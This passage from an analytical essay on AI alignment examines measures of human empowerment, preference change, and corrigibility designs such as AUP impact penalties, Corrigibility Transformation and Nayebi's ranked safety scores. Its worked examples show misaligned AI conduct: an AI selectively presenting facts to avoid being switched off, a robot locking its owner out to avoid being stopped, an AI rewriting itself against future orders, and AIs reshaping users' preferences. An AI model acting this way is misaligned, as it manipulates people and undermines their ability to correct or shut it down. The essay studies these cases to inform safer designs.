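| Sen | Options that people have reason to value | Attainment power with a list of goals chosen by human judgement |
| Kreps | The best option for each possible taste, averaged over tastes | Turner and colleagues' POWER |

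The differences become smaller when the AI knows little about the person. Foster notes that if every possible order of preference is equally likely, averaging over them can give the same ranking as counting the options. For example, if each option has an independent random value between 0 and 1, adding a third option raises the average value of the best option from 2/3 to 3/4. An AI that starts from Kreps's formula and knows nothing about a person's tastes will therefore always prefer the longer menu.

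Kreps's formula can't account for the gambler's wish for fewer options either, because the best option on a menu never gets worse when the menu grows. Foster writes that few people would deny that an extra option leaves a person at least as free. This is plausible as a claim about freedom. If it is right, the gambler wants less freedom, for good reasons that none of these rankings include.

### When following people's wishes costs them options

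The cases so far suggest that an AI should pay more attention to what people want. But Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI which does what people intend will gradually change their intentions, because simple and predictable wishes are easier to satisfy. People wouldn't necessarily notice, since feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control.

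They propose that the AI give each of a person's goals a value f, which reflects both how much the goal contributes to long-term well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. Only goals that promote well-being count. The person's agency is the sum of these values, with a penalty for losses:

K = Σ Uᵢ × f(gᵢ)

Here f(gᵢ) is the value of goal i after the AI's action. Uᵢ is 1 if the value hasn't fallen and some other number ζᵢ if it has. (This ζ is unrelated to the exponent in attainment power.) The AI adds K to its estimate of how well each action serves the person's intent, and chooses the action with the highest total. The penalty prevents a large gain in one goal from offsetting the complete loss of another.

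This formula handles the gambler's case well, because blocking the betting sites doesn't lower his total if betting isn't a goal that promotes well-being. But it heavily penalizes the woman's expensive dinner. Suppose she has ten goals worth 1 each, the dinner makes each of them 1% harder to achieve, and ζ is one half. Her total drops from 10 to 4.95, because the penalty halves the value of any goal that falls at all. If she lost one goal entirely and kept the other nine, her total would be 9. The formula therefore penalizes small sacrifices even more than empowerment does, unless her wish for the dinner has enough weight in the other term.

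Mitelut and colleagues support their worry with simulations. In the first, a simulated person chooses at random among four actions that give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, respectively. All four give an average reward of 1. An AI that learned the actions' values by watching still ranked some above others, and its ranking changed as the rewards came in. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, it ranked the four actions first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time.

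In another simulation, the value a person placed on each of four actions drifted at random, and all four stayed in use. A second version added an AI that recommended the action it thought most valuable and slightly raised the person's liking for it. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influence, yet after 10,000 steps the person chose one action almost every time. Freezing the AI's view of the person's values at the start slowed this narrowing but did not stop it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift a value preserved the range of choices better.

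The nudge has a larger effect than its size suggests. Ten thousand random steps of size 1 mostly cancel out, typically moving a value about 100 from where it started, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 in one direction move it 50. The researchers also built the nudge in, so the simulation shows what steady influence can do to someone's choices, but not that an AI trained to follow people's intentions would learn to influence them.

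Empowerment wouldn't detect this loss, just as it didn't detect the AI's selective use of facts about its off switch. The simulated person could still take any of the four actions, so their empowerment stayed at 2 bits.

The two sides disagree about how much weight to give a person's present wishes. For Cannell's critics, the monk's wish for fewer options is reason enough for his AI not to stand in the way. Mitelut and colleagues think the AI may have caused that wish, and Cannell makes a similar argument about Bob's tumour. The two sides also disagree about who should judge. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more and more of the evaluation of people's agency, because they expect people not to notice when they lose it.

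The number of options a person gives up doesn't show whether the wish to give them up is their own. A man who enters a monastery after years of reflection gives up the same options as a man whose AI spent a year steering him there. To treat the two men differently, an AI would need some other way to tell whether each man's wish is his own.

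## Changing or overriding what people want

When a measure of power is undefined or misleading for somebody, a designer can keep the formula and change the preferences that go into it. There are three ways to do this, which are easy to confuse because they can produce the same number. Suppose Ana and Ben each give the other's total well-being a weight of 1, so that their equations have no solution. An AI could persuade Ana to care half as much about Ben. Its designer could instead leave Ana as she is and enter a weight of 0.5 for her in the calculation, or enter the weight she would settle on if she had unlimited time, full information and a calm mind. If that weight is also 0.5, all three methods give Ana a total of 9 and Ben a total of 12, but only persuasion changes how much Ana cares about Ben.

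### Wanting less

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture on political freedom, Isaiah Berlin (1969) at first treated liberty as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires. He later corrected this because, in a passage quoted by Mises Daily, he saw that on this definition he "could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them", which implies that conditioning people to want very little would make them freer.

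Suppose the man in the hallway wants to visit all four rooms, but only the kitchen is unlocked. He can fulfil a quarter of his wishes. If an AI talks him out of the other three, he can fulfil all that remain, though three doors are still locked. His empowerment is 1 bit before and after, because he can go to the kitchen or stay where he is. His attainment power doesn't change either, because goals he can't reach add nothing to the sum. But if the AI takes its list of goals from what he wants, it can raise his attainment power by giving him more wishes that he can already fulfil. If he wants only to cook in the kitchen, he has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and if he also wants to read there, he has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

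People also shrink their own wishes to fit their circumstances. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such wishes *adaptive preferences* and distinguished them from the wishes of people who deliberately train themselves to want less. Sen argued that people who have been poor or subordinate for a long time learn to be content with very little, so measuring their satisfaction understates their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for less pay than the men got and didn't protest because she thought that was how things were. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship that finds unequal power similarly affects what people want from work, care and obedience.

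An AI that asked Jayamma for her goals might never hear of equal pay, so it would have no reason to help her get it. Equal pay could still count under Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach, but somebody has to decide which abilities matter. Elster suggested a test that requires less judgement. If a person is free to have something and still doesn't want it, necessity can't be the reason. An AI could apply this test by getting Jayamma the offer of equal pay before asking whether she wants it. This favours empowerment, because an AI that widens people's options makes the test possible. But the test isn't always available. A painter who goes blind and comes to love music has adapted to necessity, and nobody can offer her sight to find out whether her love of music is sincere.

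A persuasive enough AI could make empowerment defined in every case by changing what people want, because each undefined case depends on a preference that the AI could replace. It could give the woman with circular preferences a settled favourite drink, and talk the monk out of caring how much power he has. This would work equally well whether or not anything was wrong with the original preference, which is a good reason not to trust this solution.

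### Wanting more

An AI that maximises people's later empowerment has a reason to make them more ambitious. Suppose a young man is 90% likely to enter a monastery, where he will have 3 bits of empowerment, and 10% likely to stay outside, where he will have 10. His expected empowerment after the decision is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 bits. If the AI makes him want influence, so that he is 90% likely to stay outside, his expected empowerment rises to 9.3 bits.

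This also makes the man want what the formula rewards, but it does so by removing his reasonable wish for a simple life and leaving the formula unchanged. He may not be happier, because someone who always wants more influence will be reluctant to use what he has. Harms's penalty for moving people's values away from what they would have been without the AI would discourage this, but it would also discourage good advice.

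### Authorship and consent

People are likely to approve of such changes afterwards. The man who now wants only the kitchen is content, and the man who gave up the monastery is glad to have his career. As with brainwashing, their approval can't justify what the AI did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* defines positive liberty as acting in a way that takes control of one's life and realises one's fundamental purposes. If an AI chose a man's purposes, he may realise all of them and regret nothing, yet not have controlled his life in the sense most people care about.

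Consent in advance answers much of this objection. A smoker who asks an AI to help her lose her craving has chosen the change herself, even if the AI does most of the work. But advance consent can conflict with later wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order a burger. In another version, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She eventually eats badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

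### Which self is to judge

To make the question exact, Carroll and colleagues change the usual mathematical model of a decision. Normally a single reward function R scores every action. In their version the score also depends on the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. The total score for a course of events is then

U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

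and the designer has to say which θ to use at each step.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories. He initially scores this at −100, but the first exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores it at 100. An AI that scores each step by what he wants at the time loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, so its total is positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple world in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one. If the changed person can get a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that looks far enough ahead will change them.

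Using only the person's original preferences isn't safe either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that used only his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose a judge:

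| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early wishes, or make the person miserable, as with the poet |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping them to become wiser than that |
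| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of their wishes unchanged | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set that is |
| Every self the person could become, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

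They conclude that each option either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The last one, their own proposal, has the best claim to respect the person, because no possible self would judge that the AI had made things worse. But it also gives every possible self a veto, including the conspiracy theorist. The man's original self wants the AI never to show him the theories, while the believer wants it always to show them, so the AI can do nothing.

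This difficulty remains even if the AI knows every reward function and how its actions would change them, as Carroll and colleagues assume. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the AI takes a shy man to a choir, which he dreads (−100) and then loves (100). Most people would judge the choir and the conspiracy theories differently, but a formula that contains only the scores treats them the same. Their model also can't directly represent the smoker's wish to lose her craving, because the reward functions score actions and not changes from one reward function to another. They acknowledge this and suggest that adding such preferences could help show which influence is legitimate.

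*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from changes it may ignore. If someone's later answers come from thinking about all the information in front of them, those answers deserve more weight. If they skipped some of the information, the AI could reasonably keep to their earlier answers. The AI therefore can't simply use the latest answer and has to know why it changed. However, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that personalised assistants target a user's currently inferred preferences and so fail to account for change.

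Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They want designers to govern the whole course of a person's preferences and keep it coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection. They also want it to leave the person empowered when the future is uncertain. These requirements are sensible, but protecting people from manipulation depends on distinguishing it from counsel, which Byrnes couldn't do. A designer who is responsible for where people's values end up also has a great deal of power over them.

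### Editing the calculation and leaving the person alone

A designer can leave people's minds alone and instead delete awkward preferences from the calculation. Economists and philosophers have long considered doing this in theories of social welfare, mostly to keep out preferences about other people. John Harsanyi, whose theory of morality otherwise respects people's preferences, excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, about what someone has or does, from *external* preferences, about what others should have or do. In one of his examples, people who never swim want the town to build a pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wish, the swimmers' own preferences get extra weight merely because others approve of them. Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences", and defended it partly by arguing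 that people have some preferences they would rather not have.

Deleting preferences fixes the cases where preferences form a loop. If the designer removes Ana's and Ben's concern for each other, each has a total of 3, their private well-being. Deleting Alice's wish for whatever the servants choose leaves her ordinary taste in food, if she has any. Deleting the monk's wish for little power removes the contradiction. But breaking a circle of preferences requires an arbitrary choice of which preference to delete, and deletion doesn't help a woman who is indifferent to everything, because she has no preferences to delete.

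If the designer deletes goals that concern other people, the AI serves a person who doesn't exist. Suppose a woman wants to deliver food to homeless people, visit a sick friend, drive elderly neighbours to the polls, and play her cello. Her AI can mend either the cello or her van, which she needs for the first three goals. With her real goals, mending the van gives her log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of attainment power and mending the cello gives her 0, so the AI mends the van. After the deletion, only the cello counts, so the AI mends that. Her altruism is sincere and takes up most of her life, yet the AI treats it as an error. If she didn't play the cello, the deletion would leave her with no goals and an attainment power of minus infinity, which is one of the failures it was meant to prevent.

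Dworkin's argument doesn't justify this, because he objected to counting some people's interests twice in a decision that affects everyone. An AI that serves only this woman doesn't add up anyone else's preferences, so it counts nothing twice. Harsanyi's exclusions are also much narrower, since they remove malice and leave kindness. They would be useful in an AI that might otherwise help a man ruin his neighbour, but they don't solve the problem of Ana and Ben, whose equations fail because of love.

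The designer might try to change as little as possible, and reduce Ana's and Ben's weights only until the equations have a sensible solution. Any weight below 1 will do, so there is no smallest change. If both weights are a and both private figures are 3, each total is 3/(1 − a):

| Edited weight | Each person's total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 300 |

The designer's choice therefore determines the answer almost entirely.

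Deference is a harder case. A patient may want whatever treatment her doctor recommends because she trusts the doctor more than herself. An AI that disregarded that wish would be acting on her own medical opinions, which she trusts less. When people defer to the AI itself, there is more reason to disregard the wish, because the AI may have caused it. But some people will have good grounds for that trust, and an AI that disregarded it would be overruling them.

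*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that the theory of rational choice does not determine which preferences are acceptable, so a designer who deletes some of them is applying a moral standard from somewhere else. The paper argues that this standard should be explicit. It proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their role, such as being a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. This is more honest than calling the edited list the woman's preferences, but the measure then no longer rests on her preferences alone.

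### What people would want after reflection

Instead of choosing the edits, the designer could use the preferences a person would reach under ideal conditions. A well-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Byrnes considered using the same idea to define manipulation. Under this definition, an AI would counsel a person if it moved them towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time and good conditions, and manipulate them if it moved them away.

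This could fix several of the misleading cases. On reflection, Jayamma might well want equal pay, and the gambler would presumably want the AI to keep blocking betting sites at two in the morning. Someone with circular preferences might notice that she had overlooked something about juice. It would help less with preferences that are reasonable but hard to represent. Ana and Ben may love each other just as much however long they reflect, and the woman who can't rank being a judge against being a cellist may find that neither is better. If the monk still wants a simple life, the AI should help him have one, but then it is no longer maximising his empowerment.

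Byrnes's main doubt is practical. He has no idea what rewards or training environment would give a brain-like AI such an abstract motive. Trainers can reward an AI when a person approves of what it does, but they can't observe what that person would approve of after unlimited reflection. If they reward present approval instead, the AI may learn to win that approval, which it could do by changing the person.

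He also lists doubts about the idea itself, which he says he hasn't thought through in much detail. A person might go mad if they had unlimited time. Reflection might have no definite result, or a result that the person would now dislike. Many people might never arrive at true beliefs. An AI that served someone's ideal self might refuse correction from their actual self. In the smoker's case, it could hide her cigarettes whether or not she had asked for help.

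Kanwal and Tran review experiments that give reason to doubt that reflection has a definite result. People's preferences in these experiments depended on how researchers asked about them. For example, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, though the two rates were equivalent. Ideal reflection should remove simple mistakes like this one. But if people partly construct their preferences while they think, two equally careful courses of reflection could lead to different values. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested combining the results of many possible courses. The reader thought the values of the person reflecting should determine which courses to include, but those values are what the reflection was supposed to find.

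An AI that correctly identified someone's reflective preferences could still change them. Carroll and colleagues' table lists ideal reflection as a way of choosing one privileged set of preferences, so the case of the poet applies to it. Even if the man's ambition to write poetry would survive any amount of reflection, under this objective the AI should still push him into a life that will make him stop wanting to write it.

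### Learning and staying in control

An AI that never influenced people would be a poor teacher, because people who learn from an AI let it affect what they do and perhaps what they want. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* measures an agent's openness to influence as its *plasticity*, the amount of directed information that flows from what the agent observes to what it does next. The paper defines empowerment as the flow in the other direction, from what the agent does to what it observes next.

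The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. If a woman and an AI do nothing but exchange messages, her openness to the AI equals the AI's influence over her, so even a well-intentioned AI can't increase one without increasing the other.

The paper also proves that the two flows share a limited total. Over the same stretch of time,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

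where m is the smaller of two amounts, the most information that the agent's actions could carry and the most that its observations could carry. If the woman and the AI exchange ten yes-or-no messages each, m is about 10 bits. If the AI's messages account for 7 bits of what she says, her messages can account for at most 3 bits of what it says. Neither quantity can be at its maximum unless the other is zero.

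The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and chance controls the light, so the mouse can learn the most there. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has the most influence but learns nothing about how the light behaves on its own. In the rooms between, the mouse has some influence and can learn something.

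The theorem limits *effective* empowerment, but someone who wants to learn from an AI and stay in control of it doesn't have to give up any *potential* empowerment to listen. For example, a woman who takes advice from an AI all afternoon, with a working off switch beside her, still has 1 bit of potential empowerment over whether it keeps running.

The limit also matters only when the two flows together come close to m. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi reports on a seminar where Abel, the paper's first author, explained that an agent with little plasticity and little influence can gain either without losing any of the other. At the same seminar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that children and many young animals begin with high plasticity and little influence, and gradually exchange plasticity for influence as they grow up. Adults can alternate between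 the two on a smaller scale, because the theorem compares the flows only over the same period. For example, a woman could let the AI explain a subject on Monday and have it stay quiet on Friday while she decides what to do.

Near the limit, though, the choice of objective matters. An AI that maximised her effective empowerment over every short period would have a reason to stop telling her things, since anything that changed her behaviour would leave less of the total for empowerment, while one that maximised her plasticity would have a reason to keep her listening and never let her steer the conversation. The paper recommends a balance between the two but doesn't say where it should be.

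Plasticity is also an imperfect measure of learning. It is always zero in an environment without chance, because the agent's own past actions determine everything it observes. A woman who looks up her symptoms in an encyclopedia that always gives the same answer would have no plasticity, even if the answer led her to see a doctor. The paper acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, and suggests measuring how observations affect an agent's beliefs or memory instead of its actions.

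The measure also doesn't depend on whether the influence is good for her. If the AI gives her a selective account of the subject on Monday, it still influences her decision on Friday, even if it stays silent that day. A designer could detect that influence by measuring the flow from Monday's messages to Friday's actions. But this measurement, like effective empowerment, can't distinguish a selective account from a fair one.

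## Restricting what the AI may affect

A designer can limit the AI instead of changing anyone's preferences. A limit might apply to how much the AI changes, what it tries to influence, how far ahead it looks, or how hard it tries to get a high score. This avoids having to decide what people ought to want. However, someone must still choose what the AI may do, and the limits prevent helpful actions as well as harmful ones.

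### Penalties for changing too much

An *impact penalty* lowers an AI's score when its actions change the world. A well-known version is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020. The designer lists some extra goals that nobody has asked the AI to pursue, and the AI loses points for any action that changes how attainable they are. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of this form:

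penalty(a) = (1/k) × Σ |E[uᵢ | nothing] − E[uᵢ | a]|

Here k is the number of extra goals, uᵢ is how attainable goal i is on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is an average over the situations the AI thinks it may be in. In the first term the AI does nothing for one step, and in the second it takes action a.

Suppose we add two goals to the example of the man in the hallway: that he can reach the kitchen and that he can reach the garden. The kitchen door is open, but the garden door is locked.

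| Robot's action | Kitchen | Garden | Penalty | Man's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Unlock the garden | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.58 bits |
| Lock the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Lock the kitchen and unlock the garden | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

The formula measures the size of a change but ignores its direction, so giving the man a second room gets the same penalty as shutting him in. If the robot maximises his empowerment minus λ times the penalty, it gains 0.58 bits by unlocking the garden and loses λ/2, so it leaves the garden locked whenever λ is above about 1.17. The robot would never have locked the kitchen even without the penalty, so here the penalty can only prevent it from helping.

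One reason to count increases is that an AI able to attain more goals has gained power, which a designer may want to discourage. Heitzig and Potham point out that impact measures take the AI's perspective and don't measure what people can do. If the same formula covers the man's goals, it also discourages the AI from making him more able to attain them.

The penalty is more useful when empowerment is misleading. Suppose the robot could take away four attainable goals and give the man seven useless switches, raising his empowerment from 3.70 to 9 bits. The attainability of all four goals would fall from 1 to 0, so the penalty would be 1, and any λ above 5.3 would prevent the swap. But the penalty can't exceed 1, and extra switches raise empowerment without limit, so even with λ = 20, about 240 switches would make the swap worthwhile again.

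A designer could count only losses of human power. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule of this kind, under which the AI pursues some other aim but may never let people's long-term power fall below its starting level. They warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. If a storm is about to cut off a village, its people will lose power whatever the AI does, so the rule forbids every action.

The penalty also depends on what is assumed to happen when the AI does nothing. In the 2025 version, Nayebi assumed that the world stays exactly as it is, but in the February 2026 version, the rest of the world keeps changing. Suppose the garden door is open and the wind is about to slam it shut, which would lock it. Under the older definition, the robot's penalty is 0.5 for letting the door shut and 0 for propping it open. The newer definition swaps these penalties.

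The penalty is defined for every kind of person, since it uses a fixed list of goals and contains no logarithm, but adding it to an undefined objective doesn't make that objective defined. Infinite empowerment minus a penalty of 1 is still infinite, and the monk who wants little power still has no consistent score. Byrnes adds that impact penalties can't distinguish counsel from manipulation, because changing someone's goals has large effects either way. He also thinks AUP depends on the idea of uncaused choice, which he rejects.

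### Not caring what people end up wanting

Another restriction limits the AI's aims. The AI gives people relevant information but has no preference about what they decide or come to want. They may well change their minds, but the AI doesn't choose its words to move them in any particular direction.

This fits how people usually think about manipulation. In the off-switch case, the AI knew ten relevant facts and told the woman only the five that favoured leaving it on. An indifferent AI with time for only five would have no reason to pick those. If it chose at random, it would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking them.

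Byrnes likes much about this but rejects it, because he wants AI systems to explain difficult truths, including truths about how to make AI safe. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another approach. In the switch case, if the woman misheard one of the facts and thought it supported the opposite conclusion, an AI that didn't care what she ended up believing would have no reason to correct her. Byrnes doubts that an AI could explain anything new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understood it.

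A designer might try to make the AI care whether she understands each fact but not what she does about the switch. Byrnes anticipates this and answers that beliefs and desires are too entangled to separate, so an AI that influences one also influences the other. Separating them would help somewhat in the switch case, because an AI that wanted her to understand all ten facts would leave her equally likely to choose either option. But in that example, somebody has already listed the relevant facts. A reader of Byrnes's essay also pointed out that an AI eager to explain the truth looks much like one eager to explain a conspiracy theory it believes.

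Another reader would forbid the AI from trying to influence people's beliefs except in permitted ways, which would often be short-term and depend on the situation. A tutor could then try to get a pupil to understand today's lesson, but not to become a socialist. This is probably close to how people judge tutors, but it requires a list of permitted aims for every kind of conversation.

Indifference removes the AI's motive to create a convenient preference, such as a desire for whatever the AI chooses. This makes undefined cases rarer, but those that arise in other ways remain undefined. The preferences of someone who already defers completely to the AI still give it no guidance, and Ana and Ben's equations still have no solution when each gives the other's happiness a weight of 1.

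### Limits in time and scope

An AI that cares only about the near future has less reason to start long campaigns, including one to change its principal. Harms suggests making the AI care mainly about the present, either a single step or a short window around it, so that it serves its principal's current self.

A reader objected that such an AI might rewrite itself. On 6 November, it cares about serving the owner as she is that day. It can predict that on 7 November it will serve a slightly different person, who may cancel the previous day's orders. It therefore has a reason to alter itself so that it keeps serving the owner of 6 November, whatever she says later. The reader also considered an AI that doesn't care what happens later, but thought it might be bad at long tasks and might still rewrite itself.

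Harms's intuitive answer was that a corrigible AI that noticed this would tell its owner, in case it was a flaw she wanted to fix, and would leave things alone if she already knew. His other answer uses his formula for power, which counts the AI's own conduct tomorrow as part of the outcome that today's owner scores. If her order suggests that she wants the AI to keep listening to her, rewriting itself would lower the score. Whether the order suggests this depends largely on what people with other values would have ordered. If almost the only people who would ever order paperclips are people who want nothing else, the AI will read the order as a wish for paperclips forever and may lock itself into that goal. Harms agreed that this would be a problem.

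The reader accepted the reply for a single step but still doubted that anyone could train a competitive AI with such short-term goals. He also wanted an AI that would work on a task and stop when told to, without first making that instruction harder to give. Harms didn't settle that case in the exchange, and his second answer relies on a formula he has since told people to discard.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes another short-sighted design, which turns an ordinary goal into one that makes the AI accept corrections and orders to shut down.

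1. Give the AI a way to reject any update at no cost.
2. For each action, have it predict how well its original goal would go if it took that action and rejected all updates.
3. Have it choose the action with the best prediction, looking no further than the current step, but without actually rejecting anything.

Suppose a robot's task is to clean ten rooms, and there is an even chance that its owner will stop it after five. The robot could lock the owner out, but that would take as long as cleaning one room. An ordinary robot would clean 7.5 rooms on average if it left the door unlocked and nine if it locked it, so it locks the door. The altered robot makes its predictions as if it would ignore the owner, so it predicts ten rooms with the door unlocked and nine with it locked. It therefore leaves the door unlocked, and it stops when the owner tells it to.

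*Corrigibility Transformation* claims that goals built this way perform as well as any corrigible goal can, let people intervene mid-action, and discourage deliberate self-modification, which was the reader's worry about Harms's plan. Tests in small grid worlds, and with language models given the idea in their prompts, produced corrigible behaviour. Prompting can show that a model can follow the scheme, but not that training would give it the goal. The robot also plans as though nobody will interrupt it, so it might take a boiler apart in midwinter without allowing for an order to stop halfway.

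A blunter restriction is to limit how far into the future the AI's values extend. One reader of Byrnes's essay gave up on defining manipulation and proposed an AI that values nothing beyond the next five years or so, reasoning that it couldn't remake the universe in that time. It could still do a lot of damage in five years, and it would give no weight to what happened afterward. If it managed someone's money, for example, it would be willing to borrow any sum that fell due in the sixth year.

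Limits can also apply to the AI's scope. Another reader thought an AI that invents tools but takes no part in deciding how people use them would be "straight empowerment", because the hard questions arise only when people hand part of a decision to the AI. A man with a better saw seems more powerful in every sense, but people still have to choose among the tools and learn what they do, and they would probably need the AI to explain an advanced technology.

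A deadline removes one undefined case. Heitzig and Potham's equations can have several solutions only if the world can return to an earlier state, and it can't if the state includes the time and there is a last step. The equations therefore give each person one value instead of competing pessimistic and optimistic ones, but that value depends on the deadline. A deadline doesn't remove the monk's contradiction, which arises at the last step itself, or the woman's circular preferences among tea, coffee and juice.

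### Softer maximisation

Heitzig and Potham leave the goal alone and soften the way the robot pursues it. If Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that the robot expects people to have after action a, then

probability of a ∝ 2^(βQ(a))

At β = 0 the robot acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best-scoring action. Each extra bit of score multiplies an action's odds by 2^β, or 32 in the simulation, where β = 5.

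A finite β makes the robot less likely to exploit errors in the measure. It also lets the robot sometimes try actions that look worse, and so improve its model of the world. Heitzig and Potham describe a trade-off in which a high β makes the robot avoid actions that their measure correctly marks as disempowering, but also makes it seek out actions that only seem empowering.

The protection is weakest where the measure is most wrong, as the two decisions in the table show. In the first, the robot can give the man in the hallway a second room, which is the correct choice and raises his attainment power by 0.58 bits. In the second, a designer has counted every possible path as a goal, so the board of useless switches scores 9.2 bits, compared with 4.8 for the four real goals.

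| β | Chance of unlocking the second room | Chance of choosing the useless switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 5, the robot fails to help the man about one time in eight and still picks the switches almost every time. Lowering β makes the large mistake less likely, but it remains at least as likely as the right choice. Lowering β therefore helps mainly with small errors, where the wrong action scores only slightly higher than the right one.

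Softening doesn't fix hopeless states either, because a person with no attainable goal still has a power of minus infinity at any β above 0. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small constant ε to the sum before taking powers, and to the robot's own score, which guarantees that the robot's equations have at least one solution. The designer's choice of ε then determines the power assigned to a hopeless state, which is about −10 bits with ε = 0.001 and about −20 bits with ε = 0.000001.

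There may also be several solutions, because the robot's policy depends on people's power, which depends on the robot's policy. At β = 0 the robot ignores its scores, so there is only one solution once it has a fixed model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham conjecture, but haven't proved, that a designer could single out one main solution by following this one as β rises.

### Ranking safety above the task

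Nayebi's design combines several of these limits. It begins with a proof that an AI maximising a single reward can't be corrigible in every environment, if it can shut itself down, tamper with its reward, or reach disasters that its reward happens to favour. Nayebi therefore gives the AI five separate scores:

| Rank | Score | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or shutting down without it |
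| 2 | Access to the off switch | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the AUP penalty |
| 5 | The task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

The AI maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with gaps between the weights that should stop success at the task from outweighing safety. For example, if B = 1 and the smallest impact that matters is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. If the AI lies, its truthfulness term falls from +22 to −22, a loss of 44 points. Lying could gain it at most 21 points from lower impact and 2 from the task.

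For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no measured impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof holds even if the person makes mistakes or knows very little. But an AI can satisfy all of this and still do more harm than good. To prove that the person benefits on average, Nayebi needs two further assumptions:

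- *Vigilance*: the person switches the AI off whenever, given what they have seen and heard, letting it act would be worse than stopping it.
- *Caution*: switching the AI off does no harm on average.

A real AI would learn the five scores imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in one round is at most C × ε, where ε combines errors in planning and in the scores, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above, C is about 11, so guaranteeing a chance below 1% requires an ε below 0.0009 on a scale of about 160 points.

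Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to AI systems that make copies of themselves, provided the copies inherit the same scores. However, the extension covers only an AI that barely looks ahead. One of its assumptions requires the gaps to exceed an amount that grows with the discount factor γ, and the weights can meet all the conditions together only if γ is below 1/11. The AI must therefore give the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the present one. The limit on violations is also weak, because it multiplies the error by at least 2.6 billion after ten rounds.

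The many-round proof of benefit has a worse problem. It requires the task's expected usefulness in every safe situation to be at least B, which is also the maximum possible. Because the required minimum equals the maximum, the formula allows no error. The guarantee therefore covers only a perfectly built AI for which every safe situation is as useful as possible.

Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every AI an attacker has altered, whether it will ever break the rules, though checking whether it does so within a fixed number of steps is feasible. Nayebi doesn't present the design as a ready-made solution for current language models.

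The ranking doesn't stop the AI from telling the woman five facts in favour of leaving it on, because every fact is true and the switch still works. One of Nayebi's suggested impact goals is about whether somebody *could* turn the AI off, and somebody still could. If the first four scores are equal, the AI's choice depends on the task, which may go better if the AI stays on. Nayebi argues that the impact score blocks true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes, but leaving an AI on for another day is usually reversible. Vigilance rules out this case only if we assume the woman recognises that the AI selected the facts to persuade her.

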